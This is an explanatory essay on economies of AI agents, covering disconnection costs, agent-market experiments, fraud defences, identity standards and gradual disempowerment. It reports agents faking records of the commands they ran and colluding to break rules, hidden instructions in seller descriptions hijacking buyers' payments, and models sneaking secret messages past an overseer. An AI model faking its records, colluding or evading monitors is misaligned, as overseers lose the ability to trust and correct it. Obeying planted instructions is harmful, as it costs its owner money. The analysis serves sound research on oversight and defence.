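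A threat to cut off the layer works only if the people making it could bear the consequences. Suppose misbehaving agents cost a country 5 million euros a day, and disconnecting the layer would cost its firms and hospitals 2 million. The government has good reason to disconnect it, so the companies that run the layer have good reason to give way first. Ten years later the agents cost the country 10 million a day, but disconnection would cost 50 million because many more firms use them. The threat is no longer credible, even though the layer needs electricity and chips as much as before.

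People can make disconnection less costly by keeping other ways to do the same work. The café owner could manage for a week without her agent if the wholesaler still had clerks to answer the telephone. But suppose two clerks cost the wholesaler 80,000 euros a year, while a long outage would cost it 1 million and is likely to happen once in 20 years. The expected loss is only 50,000 euros a year, so the wholesaler saves money by dismissing them. If 1,000 wholesalers do the same, a government that wants to disconnect the layer for that long must accept that they will lose a billion euros.

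## What can outsiders see of it, and how can they take part?

If the wholesaler dismisses its clerks, the café owner can buy filters from it only through agents. She needs some idea of what those agents are doing, so that she can tell a fair price from a bad one, and she needs a way to make deals of her own. People can have one without the other. A journalist may follow every message in a market where she can't buy anything, and most shoppers pay by card without knowing how the payment works.

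### Too fast to interrupt

Stock exchanges were an early case of machines dealing with one another faster than people can follow. In 2013 the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues published a study of sudden jumps in share prices. They defined a jump as a price moving in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changing by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. According to Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us*, they found 18,520 of these crashes and spikes between January 2006 and February 2011, and the number rose as the durations fell below human response times.

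*Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) calls this almost one event per trading day, but the period had about 1,300 trading days, so the rate was about 14 a day across all the shares in the study. The paper also suggests that such small fractures might add up to a large crash, because market volatility rose with the cumulative number of events. This is weak evidence because a cumulative count never falls, so it will seem to match anything else that rose in those years.

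Later work casts doubt on how much the machines were to blame. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, examined 100 heavily traded American shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. About a third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, nearly all in American Airlines during a short squeeze, when investors who had bet on a fall had to buy shares back at rising prices. Henrichs and colleagues think the usual cause is a brief shortage of offers to buy or sell. Any trader, human or machine, can create one by cancelling offers, and a single large order can then move the price a long way. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) instead attributes such crashes to trading rules and the division of trade among many exchanges.

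Whatever the cause, nobody could have intervened within 1.5 seconds. But researchers could work out afterwards what had happened, because the exchanges recorded every trade, and by 2021 the records gave times in billionths of a second. Speed therefore limits people's ability to stop something more than their ability to understand it.

Agents that write messages to one another are much slower than trading programs, so the café owner may have time to cancel an order. If 10,000 cafés' agents make the same mistake in the same minute, a supervisor is less likely to catch it in time. She would have to rely on limits set beforehand, such as a delay before large payments. The mistake could also be harder to understand afterwards than one on an exchange, because each company keeps its own records and may not share them.

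### Too much to read, in unfamiliar words

Volume was a serious problem for the people who investigated OpenAI's July 2026 message board. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these began with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages, but most of those were fragments of files, which left about 63,000 separate messages. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person 175 hours.

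The records of the agents' work were far longer. If the 1,300 records averaged 2 million words each, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 87 years to read them all. The investigators had AI agents read them instead, but those agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check thoroughly in six days.

The messages were also hard to understand, although they were mostly in a kind of English. The first ran together a call for help, the name of a program, the number of a flaw in it and the words "no consumer", which meant that no other part of the program used what the flaw produced. Agents called another agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer in a way that might disqualify it. An outsider could recognise every word and still misunderstand the message, so a translator would also need to know what the agents were working on.

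Even a faithful translation can mislead if the original record is false. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the records, agents had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. These cases were small and obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

The investigators had a great advantage over ordinary outsiders because OpenAI gave them the records and let them question nine of its researchers. The café owner would have no right to read what a wholesaler's agent wrote to a bank's agent, so better translation of those messages would not help her.

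### Emissaries that might change sides

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes sending agents to translate conversations that people can enter but may not understand. His essay *Into the mist*, written during Moltbook's first days, compares the future internet to a room where a hundred thousand aliens are already deep in conversation. They refer to ideas that a visitor has never encountered and trade in currencies designed for them. Clark points out that a model that can translate speech can also produce it, so he expects translation agents to act as emissaries for their owners as well as inform them.

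Clark worries that these emissaries might not stay loyal. They would spend their time talking with other agents, whom he calls "their true peers", and might come to share those agents' views. He says that people will have to work very hard on technology that gives them confidence in their emissaries, but he doesn't describe the technology.

The July investigation provides some evidence for this worry. The investigators' analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. This may have been careless reading rather than disloyalty. But other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the events, and Wijk and colleagues thought that reading about agents colluding to break rules might make the analysis agents more likely to do the same. They noticed no lies from the analysis agents, but weren't confident they would have detected any.

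### How to check a translator

The translator's owner could test it on messages whose meaning she already knows. She could write plain statements, have another agent put them into the group's shorthand and mix them in with real messages. She could also use old messages whose meaning became clear from later events, such as a buyer's promise to pay 74 euros that the buyer then kept.

If a translator misreports a share f of all messages, the chance that n test messages will expose at least one error is

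1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A translator that gets 2% of messages wrong has about a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in 150 test messages. One that misreports one message in a thousand has an 86% chance of passing the same test without a mistake, and the owner would need about 3,000 messages to catch it with 95% confidence. A disloyal translator might also recognise the tests, or misreport only the messages that matter most. The test messages should therefore include things the other agents would have reason to hide, such as a plan to overcharge her.

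In a second method, several translators work separately and the owner reads only the messages on which they disagree. Suppose three translators read all 63,000 messages and each gets 1% wrong, independently of the others. They will disagree on about 1,900 messages, which one person could check in a week or so. If each gets 10% wrong, they will disagree on about 17,000, and the owner will be short of time again.

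As with the eleven voters, this works badly if the translators make the same mistakes. They should come from different makers, and none should run on a model that wrote the messages. Wijk and colleagues met neither condition. Translators also shouldn't see one another's work before finishing, since agents can talk one another into errors.

It would also be safer to keep translating separate from acting, and Clark's proposal looks weakest on this point. An agent that can only read might still give its owner a false account, but it couldn't spend her money or make promises in her name, even if other agents won it over.

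### Acting through a delegate

To buy or sell, the owner has to trust a delegate to act for her as well as translate. Economists call this difficulty the principal-agent problem. The principal is the person who wants something done, and "agent" here means anyone who acts for her, human or not. The problem arises when the agent's interests differ from hers and she can't fully see what it does.

Suppose, for example, that an estate agent earns 2% of a house's sale price, and waiting another month would raise that price by 10,000 euros. The seller would gain 9,800 euros and the agent only 200, so the agent may press her to accept today's offer. She will find it hard to object because the agent knows the market better than she does.

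The company that supplies an AI delegate would have a use for commissions, even if the delegate itself does not. If one wholesaler pays the company 3 euros per order, the delegate might buy filters there for 78 euros although another wholesaler offered them for 74. The café owner could ask to see all the offers, or get a second delegate to look for better ones, but checking would take up some of the time she uses a delegate to save.

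A delegate with no conflict of interest can still make a bad deal because it is incompetent or because a seller tricks it. Experiments so far have mostly studied these two risks. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, note that users in their simulated market lose money through their delegates' mistakes, not through misaligned incentives. Their results could therefore understate how much users would lose if the suppliers of their delegates took commissions.

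### A market for tacos and contractors

Magentic Marketplace is a simulation that Microsoft researchers built to study markets with agents on both sides. In the larger version, 100 customers' delegates dealt with 300 businesses' agents, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A delegate received a request for particular dishes and perhaps live music or parking. It searched a list of businesses, questioned some of them, received offers and paid for one. Bansal and colleagues calculated the customer's benefit as

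U = V × F − P

where P is the price paid and V is twice the average price of the items she wanted. F is 1 if the purchase meets all her requirements and 0 if it misses any of them. For a meal with an average price of $20, V is $40. A customer who pays $18 for the right meal gains $22, but if the restaurant lacks the parking she asked for, she loses the full $18.

Delegates running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the software gave them the three best-matching businesses. Delegates did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the stronger models still beat a shopper who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. The experiment supports the basic promise of delegates, that they can easily ask about details missing from a menu.

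When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so this did not test its full ability. Most delegates contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

Delegates also usually chose the first offer they received, doing so between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This discourages businesses from competing on price or quality, though it would do little harm if all the offers were alike. It is especially bad for a restaurant owner who answers by hand. She may have the best food in town and still lose nearly every order, because her competitors' agents reply while she is cooking.

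Some businesses in the simulation cheated by inventing awards and reviews, spreading fear about their competitors, or hiding instructions to the customer's delegate in their own descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models, which anyone can download and run, were much easier to fool, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business. But one of the open models, GPT-OSS-20b, got customers better results than GPT-4o in the restaurant market when nobody was cheating.

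### Do people with weaker delegates get worse terms?

In Bansal and colleagues' market, a weak delegate mainly harmed its owner by choosing badly. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a stronger agent bargaining against a weak one would also take advantage of it. They collected 100 real products, from electronics to houses, and had nine models bargain over a sample of them. Each model played both buyer and seller. Both sides had the retail price. The buyer also had its own budget, and the seller had an estimate of the wholesale price.

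Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong delegate and three other models, including GPT-3.5, as weaker ones. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained for both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. When GPT-3.5 bargained for the buyer against the same seller, the discount was 3.0%. On a 1,000-euro purchase, the difference is 31 euros.

Sellers with weak delegates earned 7% to 14% less than in a deal between two strong delegates, while buyers with weak delegates paid only 1% to 2% more. Expensive houses dominate these percentages, because the average payment was about $1.4 million. But in the wider comparison, too, changing the seller's model affected the discount much more than changing the buyer's. A weak delegate could therefore be a bigger problem for a small business, or for someone selling a used car, than for an ordinary shopper.

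The weakest models also broke their owners' instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over its budget about 12% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Some buyers told the seller their budget, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyer accepted.

Even capable delegates bargained less when they had more to spend. The average discount was almost nine percentage points lower with the largest budget than with the smallest. An owner might therefore do better by giving her delegate a lower limit than she can afford. This is riskier with a weak model, since the weak models broke low limits most often.

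These purchases were simulated, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then had a delegate with $100 to spend in a market on the office messaging system. For a week, the delegates found partners, bargained and agreed deals without consulting the employees. In the market whose deals were binding, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

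Anthropic secretly ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when the seller's delegate was Opus and for $38 when it was Haiku, with the same buyer. The average differences were smaller but went the same way:

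| Experiment | Buyer with the weaker delegate | Seller with the weaker delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Pays 1–2% more | Earns 7–14% less |
| Anthropic | Pays $2.45 more per item | Earns $2.68 less per item |

The average item in Anthropic's trial cost $20.05, so each difference was more than a tenth of the price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. If a typical participant made five or six deals, split between buying and selling, having Haiku instead of Opus would have cost her about $14 on prices alone.

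Owners couldn't make up for a weak model by telling it to bargain harder. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or for how much, once Anthropic had adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

The weaker models in both experiments are already out of date. Better models would probably prevent many of the broken budgets, but they wouldn't necessarily remove the price gap, which depends on how two delegates compare. If everyone's delegate improves equally, the person with the weaker one may lose just as much.

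### Would they notice?

Anthropic's participants mostly didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. A person who gets $38 for a broken bicycle may be pleased if she doesn't know that another delegate would have got $65.

The evidence from letting participants compare results is less clear. They saw what they would have bought and sold in all four markets, without knowing which models had acted for them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That difference could easily be chance. But with so few people, the trial could also have missed a real preference, so it doesn't prove that people couldn't notice the disadvantage of having Haiku.

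The participants were also volunteers from one AI company, trading small things with colleagues, and several had asked their delegates to be nice. People might pay more attention when selling a house, but they would normally see only one result. To know how good her delegate was, an owner would need data on many similar deals made by different delegates, as Anthropic's researchers had. A consumer organisation could collect this data by sending several delegates to buy the same goods, and could publish the prices they got.

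### Managing without a delegate

Someone without a delegate could still go to a shop or phone a supplier, as long as enough customers did the same to make serving them worthwhile for the business. She could ask a relative with a good delegate to handle a large purchase, as people already ask relatives for help with online forms. She could also work for agents that need physical jobs done, though this would give her an income but not a way to buy things.

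She might enter the agents' market herself. Bansal and colleagues say that the actions in their marketplace, such as searching, sending a message and paying, would work the same way for a human user. She could manage as a buyer, because the restaurants' agents will wait for her questions. She would compare fewer offers than a delegate could, though the delegates in the experiment didn't compare many either. Selling would be harder, because she would be competing with agents that answer at once. A market could help her by collecting offers for an hour before showing any to the buyer, so that a reply after 20 minutes would count as much as one after two seconds, but the wait would annoy buyers in a hurry.

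### What low-cost access would take

The cost of computing is probably not the biggest obstacle to giving everyone a delegate. If an ordinary errand cost 5 cents in computing and a person needed 20 errands a month, a delegate would cost 12 euros a year to run. A model ten times as expensive would bring that to 120 euros, which is a lot for some households, but a public programme could afford it.

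It is harder to give people agents as good as those businesses use, because businesses can spread the cost of improving an agent over many more deals. A retailer that spends 50,000 euros on teaching its agent to bargain and makes 100,000 sales pays 50 cents per sale. A shopper who spent the same amount and made 100 purchases would pay 500 euros per purchase. She can match the retailer only by sharing the expense with others, for example through a union, a cooperative or a public library that maintains one good agent for all its members.

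Such a delegate wouldn't have to be the best on the market. Paying slightly more for paper filters hardly matters, and a member could rent a stronger delegate to sell her house. But it would have to stay within its budget and resist fake reviews and hidden instructions, because people with little money can least afford those mistakes. Its operator should take no commission from sellers, and the delegate should keep a list of the offers it rejected so that members could check its choices. A legal duty to act in the user's interest would help only if somebody could inspect that list.

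Competition for better AI delegates could become expensive for everyone. Suppose a better delegate costs 1 euro more per deal and improves its owner's price by 2.50 euros, at the other side's expense. Each side has a reason to buy one, but once both have, the price is back where it started and each is 1 euro worse off. Giving everybody the same adequate delegate would avoid some of this spending, though anyone who could afford a better one would still be tempted to buy it.

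The other agents would also have to accept the shared delegate. It would need credentials that wholesalers recognise and a way to pay that works for people without a bank card. A wholesaler that earns more from customers with weak delegates might refuse to deal with a good public one, and the café owner would then have to find another supplier or phone one that still had clerks.

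## Can people set its rules?

A wholesaler might have to deal with the café owner's delegate, even if it would rather not, because the law or the market where it sells requires it to. Market designers, technical standards bodies, legislatures and courts can all make rules for agents, but only legislatures and courts can bind someone who never agreed to them.

### A market with a border

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) begins with the design of markets. It uses "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. A sandbox economy's permeability is how much events inside it can affect the outside economy, and vice versa.

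An impermeable market lets nothing pass between it and the ordinary economy. Agents could trade imaginary filters for play money, and researchers could watch prices collapse without anyone losing real money. But no café would receive a filter, so Tomašev and colleagues call a fully impermeable market useless for anything beyond experiments. In a fully permeable market, agents take part in the ordinary economy, and a collapse costs people real money. A semi-permeable market lets money, data and orders cross only through channels that people have defined and can close.

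One way to build such a border is to give agents their own currency. Suppose 10,000 café owners each convert 200 euros a month into it, and their agents can spend nothing else. If a fault makes every agent waste its whole budget one morning, the cafés lose 2 million euros. With company cards that had 5,000-euro limits, the loss could have reached 50 million. The border can also slow money on its way out, for example by making sellers wait a day before converting their earnings into euros.

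A market could also require a person to approve every large order, but this gets expensive. At one minute each, 10,000 requests a day would keep about 21 people busy full-time. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, the paper that proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, Tomašev and colleagues add that a very capable system might flood or manipulate the approvers. They also describe a "leakage problem". The market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but harm can get out through any channel that lets it do so.

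No single company can decide how permeable the market will be. If one wholesaler accepts only the agents' currency and its competitor takes cards immediately, customers in a hurry will go to the competitor. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a highly permeable economy to form by accident unless people coordinate to prevent it. Today's payment protocols already let an agent charge its owner's ordinary card, which fits that expectation.

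A designed market could also reduce the advantage of having a better delegate. Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction in which everyone starts with the same budget. The result passes his "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. In an agent market, each user's delegate would get an equal budget to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The market would have to check that nobody claimed more than one budget, perhaps by scanning irises or asking users to vouch for one another. A stronger agent might still bid more cleverly, and people without agents would get nothing from the auction.

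### Following one fraud through the defences

*Distributional AGI Safety* combines the border with four layers of defence: the market's own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation. The easiest way to judge these proposals is to consider how they would handle a crime.

Suppose a fraudster sets up a company that claims to sell used espresso machines and lists one that doesn't exist. In the product description, he hides an instruction telling any buyer's agent to choose this machine without comparing others. The café's agent reads it and orders the machine for 900 euros, which is within the owner's limit.

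The market could have stopped him from joining, because it would require every agent to have an identity tied to a verified legal owner. That requirement keeps out anonymous fraudsters, but this one has registered a real company and paid somebody to be its director.

The safety standards would require the café's agent to have a certificate showing that it resists hidden instructions, and the market to screen descriptions for them. Both defences work best against known tricks. Tomašev and colleagues also mention a system called CaMeL, which restricts where information can flow even after an attacker has fooled the model. It could stop the agent from sending the owner's password to the seller, but it would be less help here, since the owner did want an espresso machine and the price was within her limit.

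The fraudster's next obstacle is reputation. A marketplace can sign a digital credential confirming a seller's record, which the seller's agent can show to buyers who trust that marketplace. Our fraudster earned his by honestly selling coffee cups for two months. The market may also make him deposit a bond, which he loses if he cheats. A 5,000-euro bond deters him if he expects to be caught after five sales, because he would take only 4,500 euros. But if delivery takes weeks and he can find 40 buyers before the first complaint, he would take 36,000 euros, and the bond would be too small to deter him.

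The market could hold each payment until the machine arrives. Software can release the money automatically, but it needs a way to confirm the delivery. Tomašev and colleagues suggest an AI judge for complicated cases, and accept that somebody could manipulate the judge too. A forged courier's record might be enough to mislead it.

Monitoring has a better chance, because a monitor can see all 40 sales. It might notice that a seller of cups has suddenly started selling expensive machines, or that his earnings are passing in a circle among several agents. A circuit breaker, which halts or slows trading when activity looks dangerous, could then freeze his account. If he knows that it acts at 50 sales a week, he will stop at 49. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want monitors to keep their thresholds hidden and change them. This would also make trading harder for honest sellers, who could not find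 out in advance what might get their accounts frozen.

After the fraud, investigators could follow the money through a ledger that nobody can alter. But protecting records from changes doesn't make them accurate, as the misleading records from OpenAI's July 2026 test show. Agents might also hide messages in ordinary text. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 got secret messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors may be better at both hiding messages and finding them.

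The last layer is regulation. An authority could revoke the company's credentials, an insurer could refund the café, and prosecutors could pursue the people behind the company. If those people live in a country that won't cooperate, the insurer will probably bear the loss and charge all its customers a little more.

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one defence to be sufficient, and they say many defences still need development. The combination should work well if the layers fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers misses 20% of frauds, independently of the others, fewer than 2 in 1,000 will get past them all. But if one fraud in ten uses forged courier records that all four layers accept, at least 100 in 1,000 will get through.

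Competition could also weaken these defences, because safety checks take time and computing, so an agent that skips them can charge less. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay extra for certified agents. They also suggest charging agents for the trouble they cause others. With a fee of a tenth of a cent per message, a shop that sends 200 messages would pay 20 cents, while a seller that sends a million offers would pay 1,000 euros.

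### Finding somebody responsible

Much of this depends on knowing whose agent did what. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. It compares this to a car's licence plate. The name needn't be public, because an intermediary could keep it and disclose it only when, say, a court asked. Each running copy of an agent could also have its own ID. If the fraudster's agent created three more to move the money, the new agents' IDs could link them to the first.

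An ID can also carry certificates with claims about which tools the agent can use or how often a person reviews its work. Buyers would then have to decide whether to trust the certifier. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe (later TrustARC), a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from being certified.

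Chan and colleagues suggest shaping what agents do by giving them a separate entrance to online services. If a malicious message started spreading from agent to agent, a shop could close that entrance while people kept using its ordinary website. They also propose "oversight layers", which detect when an agent needs help and let a person or trusted software reject its next action.

One proposal for dealing with harm that has already happened is a rollback, which undoes an agent's actions. A bank could cancel an agent's 900-euro payment if the money were still recoverable. Shops may resist because they can't plan around sales that might be reversed, and owners may check their agents less if they can count on a refund. An insurer could give owners a reason to keep checking by making them pay the first 100 euros of any loss. Some actions, such as injuring somebody with a robot, can't be undone.

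According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the tools for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour are less mature than the others. That is unfortunate for small firms, because remedies would help them sooner than the other tools would. Chan and colleagues point out that rollbacks and oversight layers are useful even if few others adopt them, whereas an ID is useful only where other parties recognise it.

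### Harm without an offender

The espresso fraud had a culprit, but Hammond and colleagues are more concerned with groups of agents that cause harm even though each agent behaves acceptably. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, and agents whose owners want different things may come into conflict even if each serves its owner faithfully. In markets, agents may cooperate when they should compete.

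German petrol stations may be an example. From 2017, many of them adopted software that set prices using data such as past prices and competitors' prices. In places with two competing stations, adoption raised the margin over wholesale prices by 28%. Hammond and colleagues say the results strongly suggest that the programs learned to collude. The programs could have done this without exchanging messages, because if each learns that its rival matches every price cut within minutes, neither gains by cutting. An inspector who examined one station's software might find nothing wrong, and laws against price-fixing may not cover firms that never agreed on anything.

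Sometimes even the owners gain nothing. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both had priced a biology textbook at $24 million. Sensible-looking rules can easily cause this. If one seller always charges 1% less than the other, and the other always charges 25% more than the first, prices rise by about 24% a round, and a $100 book passes $24 million after 59 rounds.

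Certifying agents one at a time would miss both cases. Hammond and colleagues want developers to test agents together before release, though competing companies may be reluctant to share what such tests require. A market operator can also change the conditions in which agents interact, such as the smallest step by which a price can move. It is unclear which change would help, because Hammond and colleagues say in one place that larger minimum steps can obstruct collusion and in another that smaller ones may discourage it.

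Victims may also struggle to get compensation. Courts often hold somebody liable only for failing to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have expected an agent's behaviour, perhaps neither has to pay. Hammond and colleagues found very little case law on what developers and users ought to expect. When several agents contribute to a harm, a court must also divide the blame. Joint and several liability can help, because it lets the victim recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who then settle the shares among themselves. But the court must first find some responsible parties. Tomašev and colleagues see a model in company law, under which a court can hold a firm liable without deciding which employee caused the damage. To apply this to a loose group of agents with different owners, somebody would first have to decide what counts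 as the firm.

### What governments have done

In the United States, the main work on agent identity is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops technical standards and guidance. It launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes the planned guidelines as voluntary and industry-led, so it overstates the change when it calls the launch the moment when agent risk becomes "a regulatory compliance obligation". The guidelines could still become hard to avoid if large customers or insurers insisted on them.

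NIST also published a concept paper on identifying and authorising AI agents. In it, NIST asked whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task, and how organisations should issue and revoke its credentials, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that the agency hoped to build on standards that companies already use. One of them is OAuth, which lets a program use part of someone's account without their password.

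The paper drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. It should have as little access as possible, and only for a limited time. People should be involved when the stakes are high. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and keep a record that the agent can't alter.

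These principles would help against a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it. The hidden instruction in the espresso advertisement was an attack of this kind. But NIST acknowledges that existing technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and NIST's demonstrations and detailed guide are still to come.

Some binding rules already apply because they cover people and companies whatever software they use. Banks must identify their customers. American consumers have a legal right to dispute fraudulent credit-card charges. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. None of these rules gives an agent its own recognised identity. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question whether interoperability rules like the Digital Markets Act's for messaging services could apply to agents. Courts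 are adapting older liability law, as in the Florida case against a chatbot's developers.

### Going abroad or running an agent at home

Strict rules may drive business to countries without them. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements that leave no safe havens, but these could take a very long time. A country can act sooner by regulating its residents' purchases, wherever the seller is based. For example, it could ban trade with unregistered agents, an option *Virtual Agent Economies* raises. A foreign seller that earns 80,000 euros a year from European customers would hardly give that up to save 5,000 euros in compliance costs. It might well give up 3,000 euros from a small country, so large markets have far more power here than small ones. Fraudsters will ignore the registration rule, but buyers' agents could refuse to pay them.

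Agents that use open-weight models are harder to control because people can run them on their own computers, where no model company can cut them off and no cloud company can watch them. Chan and colleagues reply that others can still limit how such an agent deals with them. Markets could turn it away if it had no ID, and businesses that dealt with it could report any harm. This works for an agent trying to buy something, but it does little against one that breaks into computers, which doesn't require the owner to accept its ID, or one that passes for a human visitor on an ordinary website.

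Requiring IDs everywhere would also hurt harmless users. Someone who runs her own agent to keep her shopping private would lose that privacy if every shop required her name, and a whistleblower might lose much more. Chan and colleagues therefore don't think identity binding suits every use. A market could require a verified owner when an agent sells a 900-euro machine, but no identification when it looks up opening hours.

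### Slow rules and powerful authors

NIST published ten principles eight months after launching its initiative. In the year to November 2026, monthly downloads of MCP's development kits rose more than sevenfold. NIST doesn't have to match that pace, because a principle such as "keep access temporary" can remain valid through many versions of a protocol. Courts can also apply existing law to new software immediately.

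Delay matters more when a weak design spreads before anybody corrects it. Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which routes data can take, and the protocol lets any network claim to have a route to any other. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally announced such a route to other networks and took YouTube down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a version that verifies these claims, which is an example of lock-in. If agents came to depend on an identity system with a similar flaw, a good law passed five years later might change little.

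The companies that move fastest set the standards. Chan and colleagues warn that a business that relies on advertising could favour a protocol that makes adverts hard for agents to block. A company could also make its reputation system incompatible with others, much as a restaurant can't move its Yelp reviews to Google. An agent with 5,000 good ratings would then lose them all if it left.

The market that Tomašev and colleagues describe needs a central directory and somebody with the power to shut agents out. They worry that powerful people, or a group of agents, could capture these public controls and use them against others. They propose having several independent overseers, which would make capture harder as long as the overseers don't all depend on the same company for money or software.

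### Who gets a say

| Forum | Force of its rules | Who decides | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures and courts | Binding in their territory | Elected members and judges | Vote, lobby or sue |
| NIST | Voluntary, unless a law or contract adopts them | Agency staff, after consultation | Answer consultations or offer to join a demonstration |
| International standards bodies, such as ISO | Voluntary, unless a law or contract adopts them | Mainly national standards bodies | Join a national committee |
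| Agentic AI Foundation | Voluntary, but business partners may insist | Members, with a governing board | Join through an organisation or contribute to a project |
| A private marketplace | Binding on its users by contract | Its owner | Complain, leave or ask a regulator to step in |

Open forums don't give everybody equal influence. NIST accepted comments on its concept paper until 2 April, as Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards* reported, and anyone could respond. A cloud company can pay a team to do that, while the café owner would have had to find out about the paper and then spend her evenings on authentication and access delegation. We also can't tell from the number of responses how many came from people who will use agents rather than companies that sell them.

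She would do better through a trade association. If 3,000 cafés each paid 20 euros a year, the association would have 60,000 euros, enough to pay an engineer to work on standards for much of the year. The engineer could ask for things that matter to small buyers, such as a portable reputation or a way to reverse a bad payment. Since a standards body can't force a wholesaler to deal with the cafés' shared delegate, the association would also need to ask a competition authority or a legislature to require it.

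## Would people keep a place in it in the long run?

The café owners' association has some influence because wholesalers want its members' money and politicians want their votes. If the shared layer one day maintained itself, with machines doing every job that keeps it running, machines could probably do most other work too. Companies and governments might then have little reason to care what café owners, or anybody else, wanted, and people would need some other protection.

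### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they depend on people. They doubt that anything else would protect people as well. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Haff's rule of provision rests on the same dependence.

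This dependence could end, and people as a whole could lose influence, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. A company that keeps people to check its decisions loses business to one that doesn't. Students stop training for jobs that machines seem about to take, so employers have even fewer skilled people to hire. The companies that profit from automation spend some of the money lobbying for more of it. Governments automate their armies because their rivals are doing the same.

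Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people can get richer while their share of the economy shrinks. If the economy grows from 100 to 10,000 and people's total income rises from 60 to 200, they are more than three times as rich, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 2%, and firms mostly produce for somebody or something else. Disempowerment becomes absolute if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford food. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence, so delegating a decision doesn't count if they can still take it back.

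A government could tax the machines and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. They compare it to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need their citizens' taxes less. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of relative disempowerment because their governments spend heavily on citizens but give them little political power. Norway is an encouraging exception, perhaps because it was a democracy long before it found oil. Its history supports the advice in *Position* to pass the tax before governments lose their reason to look after citizens.

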